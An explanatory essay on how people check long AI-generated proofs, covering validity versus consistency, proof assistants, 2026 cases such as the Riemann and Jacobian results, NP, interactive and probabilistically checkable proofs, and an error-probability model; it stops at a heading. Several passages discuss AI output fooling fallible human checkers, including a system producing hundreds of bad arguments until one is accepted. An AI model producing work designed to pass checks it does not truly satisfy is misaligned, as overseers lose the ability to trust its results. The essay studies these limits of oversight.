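# Checking long chains of machine reasoning: what people can verify but could not produce, and why consistency is not truth

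## What it means to check a chain of reasoning

A chain of reasoning is a sequence of claims in which each claim should follow from earlier ones or from premises, the claims that the argument starts from. Checking a chain means deciding whether each claim does follow, and how much to trust the conclusion if they all do. AI systems now write chains that are hard for people to check. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that one of its internal AI systems had settled a famous question about whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. The proof was 166 pages long. Mathematicians interviewed by the American broadcaster NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) thought it was correct, mostly because a computer had checked a version of it, but found it very hard to read.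 James Maynard of the University of Oxford said that it had so far been very difficult to get any human understanding out of it. The experts trusted the result but learned almost nothing from the argument, and it isn't obvious what they had checked or what was left for a person to check.

### Valid, sound, consistent, true

The terms for judging arguments come from logic, and people often confuse them. A small example helps to distinguish them. In this example, "planet" means one of the Sun's eight planets.

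1. Every planet smaller than the Earth has a solid surface.
2. Mars is a planet smaller than the Earth.
3. So Mars has a solid surface.

Lines 1 and 2 are the premises, line 3 is the conclusion, and the move from the premises to the conclusion is a step. The step is *valid*, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Someone who knows nothing about Mars can see this, because validity concerns only the link between the lines. An argument is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. This one is sound because the planets smaller than the Earth are Mercury, Venus and Mars, and all of them are balls of rock.

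If "a moon" replaces "a solid surface", the argument becomes that every planet smaller than the Earth has a moon, Mars is such a planet, and so Mars has a moon. The step is still valid, but the first premise is false because Mercury and Venus have no moons, so the argument is valid but not sound. Its conclusion is still true, since Mars has two moons, but the same argument about Venus would reach a false conclusion. A correct answer at the end of a chain is therefore weak evidence that its premises are true.

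Swapping the last two lines of the original argument produces a different fault. Every planet smaller than the Earth has a solid surface, Mars has a solid surface, so Mars is a planet smaller than the Earth. Every line is true, but the argument is invalid. The same reasoning would show that the Earth, which also has a solid surface, is smaller than itself. A reader who checks only whether each line is true will miss the fault, which is in the inference from the first two lines to the third. Long proofs are vulnerable to this kind of error when their conclusions are plausible. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, observe that mathematicians often accept plausible arguments with minimal checking and save their scepticism for surprising ones.

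The last alteration is the hardest to detect. No planet smaller than the Earth has a moon, Mars is a planet smaller than the Earth, so Mars has no moon. These claims are *consistent*, meaning that no contradiction follows from them, and the step is valid. They were also consistent with everything known about the small planets in 1870, because nobody had a confirmed sighting of a moon around any of them. In 1877 Asaph Hall found both moons of Mars with a telescope, exposing a mistake that rereading the argument could not have revealed. True claims never contradict one another, so an inconsistency proves that at least one claim is false, but consistency doesn't prove that any of them is true.

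A computer check of a proof tests whether each step follows, which is a much stronger property than consistency. Press accounts sometimes blur the two. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) explained a successful check as showing that a proof "contains no inconsistencies", but that is also true of the argument about the moonless Mars.

### Written proofs and formal proofs

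In theory, a mathematical proof is a chain in which every step is valid and every premise is an axiom (a basic assumption that mathematicians share), a definition or an already proved theorem. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, by Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, describes a striking difference between this definition and the proofs in journals and textbooks, which leave out most of the steps.

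A textbook might prove that the square of an odd number is odd by letting $n = 2k + 1$ and stating that $n^2 = 4k^2 + 4k + 1$, which is odd. Anyone comfortable with algebra will accept this, but they have to supply several missing steps. "Odd" means "equal to $2k + 1$ for some whole number $k$". Multiplying out the bracket uses the distributive law more than once. To match the definition, the result has to be rewritten as $2(2k^2 + 2k) + 1$, where $2k^2 + 2k$ is a whole number because sums and products of whole numbers are whole numbers. These steps are easy, but research papers have much larger gaps of the same kind, and "by standard arguments" can stand for pages that only a specialist could write out.

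According to Klowden and Tao, this practice stays reliable because anyone may in principle demand more detail, until each step is a plain application of the standard axioms and rules of inference. They give the example of Edward Nelson, who claimed in 2011 that the usual axioms for whole-number arithmetic contradict each other. The claim sharply contradicted what mathematicians believe, but it didn't lead to a lasting dispute between schools of thought. Other mathematicians pointed out a subtle flaw in the argument, and Nelson acknowledged it and withdrew the claim.

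Readers usually don't demand the detail, though. Klowden and Tao say that mistakes in the published literature are common, and that as papers in some fields pass a hundred pages, referees don't always check them line by line unless the result is prominent. Experienced readers rely on what they call "smell", an early impression of whether an argument is convincing. This has worked tolerably well because human authors with poor intuition usually show it in other ways in their writing. There is now more to read, and AI-written mathematics can look flawless while containing an elementary blunder, which makes that impression less reliable.

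A formal proof is an argument with every step written out in an exact language, with nothing left to the reader's judgement. A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, that reads a formal proof and accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from results already proved. It rejects a proof with even one faulty step, however reasonable that step looks to an expert.

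The obstacle to putting proofs into formal language used to be the labour involved. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated that it typically takes five to ten times as long as writing a proof the ordinary way. That estimate was soon out of date, because by September OpenAI was reporting that an AI model had produced and verified the formal version of its fluid-flow proof in 17 hours.

### Four questions a checker may be asking

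Someone who claims to have checked an argument may have asked any of these:

- Does each step follow?
- Are the premises true?
- Is this the claim we cared about?
- Does anyone understand why it holds?

People rarely needed to say which of these they meant by checking, because one careful expert would normally have looked into all of them at one sitting. A case from November 2026 separated them. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and he released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* called too much for any human to digest.

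Whether the steps follow is the question that a proof assistant answers, and it took about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that several checking programs, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages, had accepted the proof. (Mathlib is a large shared library of formal mathematics.)

Mathematicians don't test axioms by observation, so checking the premises of a proof means checking that it uses only the accepted axioms and theorems already proved from them. This check is necessary because an author can add an assumption to a formal proof, and whatever follows from that assumption will then pass the proof checker. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who think they have proved something, includes a check that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Rubinstein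 (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran that check on Alpöge's code and found only the three standard axioms.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has also been writing a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, with help from three AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the Riemann Hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. If every step in the guide is valid, a reader who has only the guide would know that the thirteen statements together imply the Riemann Hypothesis, which is informative but well short of a proof.

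An argument can have sound steps and premises and still address the wrong claim. Klowden and Tao's example is Fermat's last theorem, which is the claim that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in natural numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. The usual statement leaves implicit that the natural numbers start at 1. An AI system that started them at 0 could offer $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$ and produce a formally perfect proof that the theorem is false. Only someone who knows what Fermat meant could notice that the proof refutes a different claim.

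In a separate check, the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves the Riemann Hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. Specialists in Lean and number theory had already vetted that statement. The communities published their comparison on 21 November. Some days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet reported such a comparison, which was out of date for the Riemann proof.

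The same kind of mismatch can affect the argument as well as the claim. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the formal version of OpenAI's fluid-flow proof does not correspond to the written manuscript, according to the Hindustan Times. Checking one therefore does not verify the other.

The Riemann proof gave mathematicians little understanding in its first days. Alpöge said he did not yet fully understand the argument, and he warned in a footnote that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out might make no sense. Maynard put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99 per cent, but he said mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true.

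Klowden and Tao describe a reader who understands a proof as having a causal story about it: which parts mattered most, which were new, and which were routine. Such a reader can guess whether the method will work on a similar problem. They can also judge how serious a mistake would be, since a misplaced sign may ruin a calculation that can be repaired without changing the proof's strategy. For most of the history of mathematics, understanding was both what people wanted from a proof and their main evidence that the steps were right, because only someone who could follow an argument could check it. A proof assistant can now check the steps, but only when the argument has a formal version. Most arguments still don't have one, so people still have to understand them to check them.

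### Where checking sits in the life of a proof

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, treats checking as one part of a longer process. The essay is based on a public lecture that Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. He asks readers to assume, and does not argue, that AI tools will soon be able to do a reasonable fraction of research-level mathematics. He then asks what mathematicians want from solving problems. To answer this, he writes down a goal, looks for a way of meeting it that nobody would be happy with, and amends the goal.

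For Tao, solving open problems should involve *generation*, *verification* and *exposition*, a clear account that other mathematicians can follow. Without verification, a flood of wrong solutions would seem to meet the goal of solving as many problems as possible, and Tao notes that every mathematician with a public email address already receives a steady supply of supposed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis. Verification alone would still allow a long, correct proof that nobody can explain. In August he wrote that a verified proof of a major result which no human understood well enough to explain might soon be a real possibility, and one appeared about three months later.

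Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma (a minor result proved on the way to the main one), which help readers see where to slow down. Tao complains that highly polished AI prose can present the hard steps and the routine ones as equally easy, which makes smooth text harder to learn from.

The stage after exposition is *publication*, which for Tao includes other mathematicians refereeing the result, digesting it and starting to use it. Authors and their tools can't do that for them. The final stage is *absorption into the standard theory*, which he calls canonicalization. Someone replaces the first proof with the right one, connects the result to related results, and puts it into the textbooks. Tao thinks this stage is the slowest and the most valuable.

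The questions about steps, premises and the intended claim all belong to verification. Understanding matters from exposition onward. Tao expects a backlog at every stage once generation takes little effort, and he sees an early sign of this in an online database of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but a substantial number have no expert who has volunteered to vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to do so.

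As a remedy, Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would count a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even after formal verification. Mathematicians split along roughly this line over Alpöge's release. According to the Hindustan Times, Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who tells his students that understanding is the goal, defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." Tao's rule concerns what mathematicians should publish and reward, and a proof that fails it can still settle whether a theorem is true. It is reasonable to call such a proof incomplete as long as readers don't take that to mean the result is doubtful.

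None of the people who vouched for those 17 million lines could have written them unaided, and Alpöge says that Claude far outpaced him towards the end. They still had good grounds for vouching, though not on every count. Which of the four questions can a person answer about an argument they could not have written?

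## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

People can often confirm answers that they could not have found. Someone who gives up on a hard Sudoku can still see within a minute that a friend's completed grid obeys the rules. Such experiences support a common slogan in discussions of AI, "verification is easier than generation", which means that checking whether an answer is correct takes less work than producing one. The slogan holds for only some problems. If it held for every kind of argument, readers would have little trouble checking a 166-page proof that no person could have written. The theory of computation gives a fairly exact account of where it holds and where it fails.

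### Certificates and the class NP

The number 64,777 is the product of two primes. Finding them by hand means dividing by the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until a division leaves no remainder. The first prime that works is the 47th, 211, and the other factor is 307. Someone who already has the pair can confirm it with a single multiplication, $211 \times 307 = 64{,}777$.

The gap grows quickly with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the schoolbook method takes about 90,000 single-digit products, which a computer finishes almost at once. Recovering the primes from their product by trial division would take more than $10^{296}$ divisions. Much faster methods exist, but nobody has published one that lets an ordinary computer factor a product of that size.

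The pair of factors is a certificate, extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer quickly. Computer scientists use certificates to define a class of yes-or-no problems called NP. A problem belongs to NP if it has a fast checking procedure $V$ such that

$$\text{the answer for } x \text{ is yes} \iff V(x, w) \text{ accepts for some short certificate } w.$$

"Fast" and "short" mean that the running time and the length of $w$ stay below some fixed power of the length of $x$. The condition applies in both directions, so when the right answer is no, $V$ must reject every certificate. "Does 64,777 have a factor between 2 and 250?" is a question of this type, and 211 is a certificate for yes.

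The definition covers only yes answers. Suppose a delivery driver asks whether a route through 50 towns is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Such a route certifies a yes, because anyone can add up the distances. If no such route exists, nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that would prove this for every map. Arguments in ordinary prose have a similar imbalance. The place where an argument goes wrong is a natural certificate that it contains an error, but there is no equally convenient way to show that it contains none.

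P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem directly. The P versus NP question is whether NP contains anything more. Most computer scientists expect that it does, which would mean that some answers are harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) still described the question as open in late November 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic had published competing proofs about a "mathematical cousin" of it. The claim that checking is easier than finding is therefore a conjecture even for the problems that suit it best. A proof that P and NP differ wouldn't show that factoring is hard, because factoring might still be in P.

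Formal proofs fit this scheme well. "Does this statement have a formal proof of at most $n$ lines?" is an NP problem if the time allowed for checking may grow with $n$. The proof is the certificate and the proof assistant is $V$. The definition of NP doesn't require that a person be able to read the certificate, so the 17 million lines of Alpöge's Riemann proof count as short for a computer.

### Programs that halt, and the option of refusing

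John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), objects that the slogan rests on a biased sample. NP is by definition the class of problems whose yes answers are easy to check, so it's unsurprising that checking looks easy there. He offers a counterexample from outside NP.

A program *halts* if it eventually stops running. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one line that prints "hello", but no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. If some procedure $H$ could, a programmer could write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program and uses $H$ to predict whether that program halts when given its own text as input. $D$ would then do the opposite, looping forever if $H$ predicts that the program halts and stopping if $H$ predicts that it runs forever. When $D$ is given its own text,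 it does the opposite of what $H$ predicts $D$ will do. $H$ is therefore wrong about $D$, so no such $H$ exists.

Individual programs can be hard to judge as well. A few lines of code can search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem by trying every combination of numbers and stopping if one works. Proving that this program never stops is equivalent to proving the theorem, which nobody could do until the 1990s. Computer Things, a newsletter about programming, describes a more general result called Rice's theorem. It says that for any non-trivial property of what programs do, no procedure can decide whether every possible program has it. That rules out a perfect bug finder, but good ones can still exist for particular kinds of program.

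However, Wentworth's example compares writing one program of your own choice with judging every program that anyone might write. When both jobs concern the same program, checking can be the easier one. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, compares discovering correct assertions about a program with checking assertions that someone else supplies. The paper formalizes the common belief that discovery is harder and proves it within its model.

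Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth that a person who asks for work can refuse whatever they can't confirm. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall doesn't need to measure a 6.000001-inch pile precisely, because they can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject one whose halting depends on an unsolved problem.

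A simple way to do this is to accept a program only if it contains no loops and never calls itself. Every program that passes will halt, and a checker can apply the rule just by reading the program's text. But the rule rejects nearly every useful program, including many that obviously halt, such as one that uses a loop to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. A looser rule could allow loops with a fixed number of repetitions, but any mechanical rule that accepts every program that halts must also accept some that don't. Otherwise, it would be the impossible procedure $H$.

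The programmer could also supply a proof along with the program. Any program that halts has a proof that it does, if only the record of its run, although that may be too long for anyone to read. Programs that never halt are harder, as *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* explains. If some set of true axioms settled every question about halting, a computer could list the theorems that follow from them until it reached a proof that a given program halts or a proof that it doesn't. That would solve the halting problem, which no computer can do. So whichever true axioms a checker accepts, some programs run forever but can't be proved to do so from those axioms. A checker who insists on proof will reject the correct claim that such a program never halts.

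How much this matters depends on whether another answer would do. Someone who wants any halting program can keep rejecting programs until an easy one arrives. A mathematician who wants to know whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true can ask for a clearer proof but can't switch to an easier hypothesis. Under the policy, a reader who can follow only 20 of 60 correct proofs wrongly rejects the other 40, and each of those may be the only proof anyone has of something people wanted to know.

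Asking again is also risky unless the checker almost never accepts a bad answer. Suppose that a reader wrongly accepts one bad argument in a hundred, and that an AI system produces 300 different bad arguments for the same false claim. If the reader's mistakes are independent, the chance that the reader accepts at least one of the arguments is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 per cent. Wentworth's answer to Christiano rested on the same worry, that checking gets hard when someone is searching for answers that will fool the checker. He added that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. Christiano thought a meaningful chance of catching bad work was enough for delegating tasks to AI, and that a hard-to-find flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. His reply works when many answers would do and the checker's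 acceptances are reliable, but it doesn't solve most of the problem when a fallible reader is checking answers to a single fixed question.

The two men draw very different conclusions about AI from this. In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of their disagreement to this difference. As he understands Christiano's view, people will be able to hand alignment research to AI systems because they can check the results. Wentworth expects the work to be bad in ways its buyers don't notice, as he believes most of the things in his house already are.

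In the discussion under the essay, Wentworth claims that most real-world problems lie outside NP. A shopper who wants the refrigerator that best serves their long-term values has no idea how to write a test that only the best one would pass. A customer who buys computer code could in principle check it with formal tools, but stating exactly what the code should do may take as much work as writing it. One commenter objected that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in the technical sense, because NP is a class of exactly stated questions and nobody has stated this one exactly. The commenter is right about the terminology, and the objection clarifies Wentworth's practical point that somebody has to specify what counts as passing a check before anyone can ask whether the check is easy.

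### Questioning a prover and spot-checking a proof

When a claim is stated exactly, a weak checker can do much more than read a certificate. In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker with modest computing power, who can ask questions and toss coins. An honest prover must convince the checker if the claim is true, and no prover, however powerful or devious, can have more than a small chance of doing so if it is false.

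Imagine a colour-blind checker holding two balls that look identical to them. A prover claims that one is red and the other green. The checker puts the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks the prover whether the balls have changed places. If the colours differ, the prover can answer correctly every time. If the colours are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. So 20 correct answers make the checker confident of a difference they can't see. The test works only if the coin toss and the swap are hidden from the prover, who could otherwise pass with any two balls.

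In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE, a result usually written IP = PSPACE. PSPACE consists of the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and, most experts believe, much more.

The central trick replaces a claim about an enormous number of cases with a claim about a polynomial at a random point. A small example shows how this exposes a lie. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and consider the formula "$x$ or $y$". The polynomial $g(x,y) = x + y - xy$ equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so summing $g$ over the four combinations of values counts the ways to make the formula true. The correct count is 3, but a dishonest prover claims 4.

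1. The checker asks for the sum over $y$ alone, as a polynomial in $x$. The honest answer is $g(x,0) + g(x,1) = x + 1$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. That would give the lie away, so the prover sends something that adds up to 4, such as $2x + 1$.
2. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7. (All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101.)
3. The prover's polynomial commits them to $g(7,0) + g(7,1) = 15$. The checker calculates the sum, gets 8, and rejects the claim.

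Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the lie goes undetected only if the checker happens to pick the meeting point, a chance of at most 1 in 101. With two variables, the checker could have just added the four values. With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, but the same exchange takes only 100 rounds. Each round fixes one more variable at random, and at the end the checker evaluates $g$ at a single point. Using a larger prime than 101 keeps the total chance of error tiny.

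Ordinary prose doesn't meet the conditions for this. The claim has to be exact enough to turn into a polynomial, and the prover must be unable to predict or dodge the questions. Mathematicians do question someone who presents a proof, and that catches many mistakes, but a phrase like "by standard arguments" doesn't stand for a polynomial that a reader could evaluate at 7. No theorem limits how often a persuasive author with a wrong proof will satisfy the audience. This is a problem for proposals to have AI systems debate each other before a human judge.

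The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, proved in 1992, removes the need for a conversation. For any problem in NP, a prover can write the certificate in an encoding that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen places, however long the certificate is. A properly encoded certificate for a true claim always passes, while anything the prover writes for a false claim fails at least half the time, so 20 independent tests leave less than one chance in a million of accepting a false claim.

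The encoding is essential because a reader who samples 20 lines of an ordinary 10,000-line proof with one false line has only a 1 in 500 chance of hitting the false one. A suitable code spreads every difference over the whole document. One simple code replaces three bits $a, b, c$ with eight, one for each possible selection of the three, and each new bit is 1 if its selection contains an odd number of 1s. In the order nothing, $a$, $b$, $ab$, $c$, $ac$, $bc$, $abc$, the message 101 becomes 01011010 and 100 becomes 01010101. Although the messages differ in only one bit, their codes differ in four of eight, so checking one random bit has an even chance of telling them apart. The constructions behind the theorem are more compact, and they also test whether the document is close to a valid encoding.

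A proof in prose has no such protection. Leaving out a "not" on page 112 changes nothing on the other pages. To encode the proof, somebody would first have to write it in a formal language, and then a proof assistant could check all of it. The PCP theorem can reduce how much a checker has to read, but it doesn't help with the translation from prose.

### One polynomial map and several long proofs

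On 19 July 2026, Alpöge announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a 216-character counterexample with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, according to Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87-year-old mathematical conjecture*.

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must have a polynomial inverse, meaning another polynomial map that undoes it. Many people, including the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and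 Wolfgang Gröbner, claimed to have proved that the answer is yes, but each attempt contained subtle errors, as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts.

Alpöge's map sends $(x, y, z)$ to three numbers:

$$\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
F_2 &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

Confirming the counterexample takes two calculations. One shows that two different points have the same image, which can't happen if the map has an inverse. At $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ almost everything vanishes and the image is $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. At $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, both $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ equal $-\tfrac12$, so

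$$\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= -\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14\\
F_2 &= -\tfrac32 + \tfrac{39}{8} - \tfrac{27}{8} = 0\\
F_3 &= 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0
\end{aligned}$$

The image is the same. (A third point, $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, lands there too.)

The other calculation shows that the determinant is constant. It involves nine partial derivatives in a three-by-three grid, and the result could contain terms in $z^2$, terms in $z$, and terms without $z$. Writing $u$ for $1 + xy$, the coefficient of $z^2$ is

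$$-18x^4u^3(u-1) - 18x^4u^3 + 18x^4u^4 = 0.$$

The terms in $z$ also cancel, and the rest simplifies to $-2$. The algebra is tedious but requires nothing beyond a first university course.

An even quicker argument shows that the map has no inverse. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, credits this argument to his former student Stefan Maubach. The map's third component factors as $x(2 - 3xy - x^2z)$. Substituting a polynomial inverse into it would have to give a single variable, but a single variable is never the product of two non-constant polynomials.

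Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that others had verified the result by the time Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London woke up the next morning. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used the proof assistant Isabelle to confirm the determinant and the three points. Their entry, dated 21 July, also extended the counterexample to every higher dimension. By November, *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) could build on the confirmed determinant and three points without repeating the calculations.

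Finding the map was harder than checking it. Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) estimates how unlikely a brute-force search was to succeed. The components have degree up to 7, so the determinant could have degree as high as 18, and making it constant means making 1,329 coefficients vanish. (The post prints 1,299, a slip that doesn't affect the point.) A general polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has only 120 coefficients. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, later reached an equivalent map by elementary algebra, making the determinant constant one coefficient at a time. He already had Alpöge's map, and took the form of his third component from it.

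The check didn't explain why the map exists. Tao explains much of this in his post by building the map from the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, which usually has three linear factors. Any of the three could have been the original linear polynomial, which is why three points share an image. One step still works by what Tao calls a miracle, for which he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. The two-dimensional conjecture remains open, and Liu (2026) says in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that it is the case experts mostly care about.

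Liu's survey includes another explicit object, a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which Alpöge and two colleagues announced in August with Claude's assistance. It is a square grid of 668 rows, with every entry 1 or −1, in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their places. Checking this means comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which nobody could do comfortably by hand, but a laptop can do the necessary multiplications, about 149 million, in seconds. The program is short enough for a person to read in full.

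The long proofs of the same year came with no comparable check. In November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on the fluid equations. It claims that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force acting on it, whereas Liu says OpenAI's September result allows such a force. This is also a claim that something exists, but the thing is a flow, with a velocity at every point in space and every moment in time, and they can't simply write it down for readers to substitute into the equations. Proofs of this type usually establish the flow indirectly, through a long series of inequalities that must all hold. If one fails, there is no final calculation that would reveal the error as a wrong determinant would. Part of the argument also depends on a numerical calculation that they had not released when Hindustan Times reported on the paper, so even a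 patient expert could not have checked the whole proof at that point.

The Riemann Hypothesis is the claim that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function, of which there are infinitely many, lie on one line. A single zero off the line would refute it, and a computer could confirm that zero's position. No finite list of zeros can prove it true, so checking a proof means checking its argument. Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At five pages an hour, eight hours a day, a person would need about 17 years to read that much once.

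## How the chance of an unnoticed error grows with length

When a careful reader finds nothing wrong in a long proof, the chance that it contains no error depends on how often the author makes mistakes, how often the reader catches them, and how long the proof is. In a simple probability model that combines these factors, the chance is low for very long proofs, even with a good reader.

### What a clean review is worth

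Let a proof have $n$ steps. The author gets each step wrong with probability $e$, and the reader notices each wrong step with probability $d$, the detection rate. For now, we assume that these events are all independent and that the reader never objects to a correct step.

A step can get past the reader in two ways. Either it is right, which has probability $1-e$, or it is wrong and the reader misses it, which has probability $e(1-d)$. These add up to $1-ed$, so the chance that the reader finds nothing in the whole proof is $(1-ed)^n$. The chance that the proof has no errors at all is $(1-e)^n$. A proof without errors always gets a clean review, so dividing the second of these by the first gives the chance that a proof with a clean review really is free of errors:

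$$P(\text{no errors} \mid \text{none found}) = \left(\frac{1-e}{1-ed}\right)^n \approx \exp\bigl(-ne(1-d)\bigr)$$

On average, the reader misses $ne(1-d)$ errors. Suppose the author gets one step in a thousand wrong ($e = 0.001$) and the reader catches nine errors in ten ($d = 0.9$). In a proof of 1,000 steps, the reader misses 0.1 errors on average. If the reader finds no errors, the chance that the proof has none is 0.90. In a proof of 10,000 steps, the reader misses one error on average, and that chance falls to 0.37.

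The table shows the same calculation for other readers, still with $e = 0.001$.

| Steps | No reader | $d = 0.3$ | $d = 0.9$ | $d = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

When a proof gets ten times longer, the reader has to miss a tenth as many errors per step to stay equally confident that none went unnoticed. For a text as long as Alpöge's 17 million lines, a 0.90 chance of having no unnoticed errors would require that at most about one line in 170 million be both wrong and unnoticed, and no human reader could come near that rate.

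With these rates, the author makes ten errors on average in 10,000 steps, and the reader finds nine. If the author repairs those without adding new ones, the chance that no errors remain is still about 0.37, because in this model the number of errors the reader caught doesn't indicate how many were missed. The corrected proof is therefore no safer than one of the same length that got a clean report, even though a referee's report with nine corrections looks thorough.

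A report of no errors in such a proof should occur only about once in 8,000 reviews, so it is a reason to doubt the assumed rates. The author may have been more careful than expected. If $e$ was equally likely beforehand to be 0.001 or 0.0001, the clean report makes the lower rate almost certain, and the chance of an error-free proof rises to 0.90. But the reader may have been careless. If $e$ is known to be 0.001 and the reader was equally likely beforehand to catch 90 per cent or 10 per cent of errors, the report makes the lower catch rate almost certain, and the chance of an error-free proof is about 1 in 4,000. How much a clean report should reassure people therefore depends on what they already know about the reader.

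### What a second reader adds

If a second reader also catches nine errors in ten, and misses errors independently of the first, the two together miss only one error in a hundred. If neither finds an error in the 10,000-step proof, the chance that it has none is then 0.90. If the second reader instead misses exactly the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 0.37.

Most pairs of readers are somewhere in between. Suppose that each reader still catches 90 per cent of errors, but 5 per cent are invisible to everyone in the field, perhaps because they all learned the same slightly wrong version of a lemma. Two clean reviews then give a probability of 0.59 that the chain is free of errors, and no number of further readers from the same field can raise it above 0.61. A reader with different training, or a check by a different method, would be more useful. Agreement among several AI checkers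 has the same limitation if they share blind spots.

### Clusters, repairs and branches

Real errors cluster, because an author who misunderstands a definition may go wrong every time they use it. Suppose the ten expected errors in the 10,000-step proof come in groups of ten, each group from a single misunderstanding. The proof then contains one misunderstanding on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.37 before anyone has read it, compared with 0.00005 for scattered errors. If the reader spots a misunderstanding nine times in ten, a review that finds none raises the chance to 0.90. For the same expected number of errors, clustering makes an error-free proof more likely, although a proof with any errors will probably have many.

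Many errors are also harmless. If a competent person could repair nine in ten of the errors that readers miss without changing the proof's strategy, the 10,000-step proof has a 0.90 chance of containing no fatal error, though its chance of being correct as written is still 0.37. The higher figure is enough for judging whether the strategy works, but not for deciding whether to copy a lemma from the middle of the proof.

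The formula treats a proof as a single line in which every step supports the conclusion. Proofs usually have branches, and the conclusion doesn't depend on all of them. If 4,000 of the 10,000 steps belong to remarks and side results that the theorem doesn't need, the chance that the theorem's proof is correct is 0.55. An author can also prove an important lemma twice by separate routes. If each route has 1,000 steps and review finds no errors in either, each has a 0.90 chance of being correct, and the chance that at least one is correct is 0.99.

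All of these corrections make long proofs look better than the formula does. However, the assumed value of $d$ may make them look better than they are, because 0.9 was only an example.

### Hume's regress

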